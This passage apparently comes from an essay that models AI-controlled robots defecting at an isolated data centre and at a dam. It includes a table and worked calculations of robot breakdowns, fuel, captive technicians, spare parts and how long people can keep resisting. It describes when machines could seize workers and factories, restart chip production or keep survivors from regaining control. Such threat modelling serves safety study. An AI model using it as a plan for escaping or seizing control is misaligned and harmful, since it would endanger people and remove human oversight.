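| Robot breakdowns | 3 percent a day | 3 percent a day |
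| Human labour | None | 2,000 technicians repair everything that breaks |
| Spare parts | None | Three years' supply |
| Time people need to build a force | 72 days | 72 days |
| Daily losses to that force | None | 2 percent |
| Time people can keep resisting | 60 days | Two years |

At the isolated data centre, running at a quarter of the load makes ten days of fuel last 40, but the robots fail sooner. Three percent break down each day, leaving only about 400 after 30 days, so *M* is 30 days. People can keep resisting for twice as long, and police and local volunteers can enter the site six weeks before the first veterans are ready. This assumes that the machines cannot capture more fuel, hire anyone or stop people from delivering food by hand.

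The dam removes the fuel limit, and the captive technicians keep all 1,000 robots working. At a 10 percent annual failure rate, half the chips would still work after about six and a half years, so the parts run out first and *M* is three years. The human force stops growing at 69 percent of the size it needs. People can sustain the effort for only two years, and the machines then have a year's supplies left and nobody to stop them from seizing more workers, parts and factories.

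Those machines would still not be self-sufficient. If they could not make new chips, they would eventually fail, and survivors might regain control years later. The defection would be irresistible only if, before then, the machines restarted chip production or made it impossible for survivors ever to regain control. Chip production's reliance on tacit knowledge and scattered supply chains, which Lee describes, would be a serious obstacle for both machines and captives.

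Small changes could also reverse the result much sooner. If people needed 36 days instead of 72 to build their force without losses, they would finish in about 64 days while losing 2 percent of it a day. The prepared country would finish in 11 days. If the technicians escaped and nobody replaced them, the machines would have too few working guards a month later, even with the dam still running.
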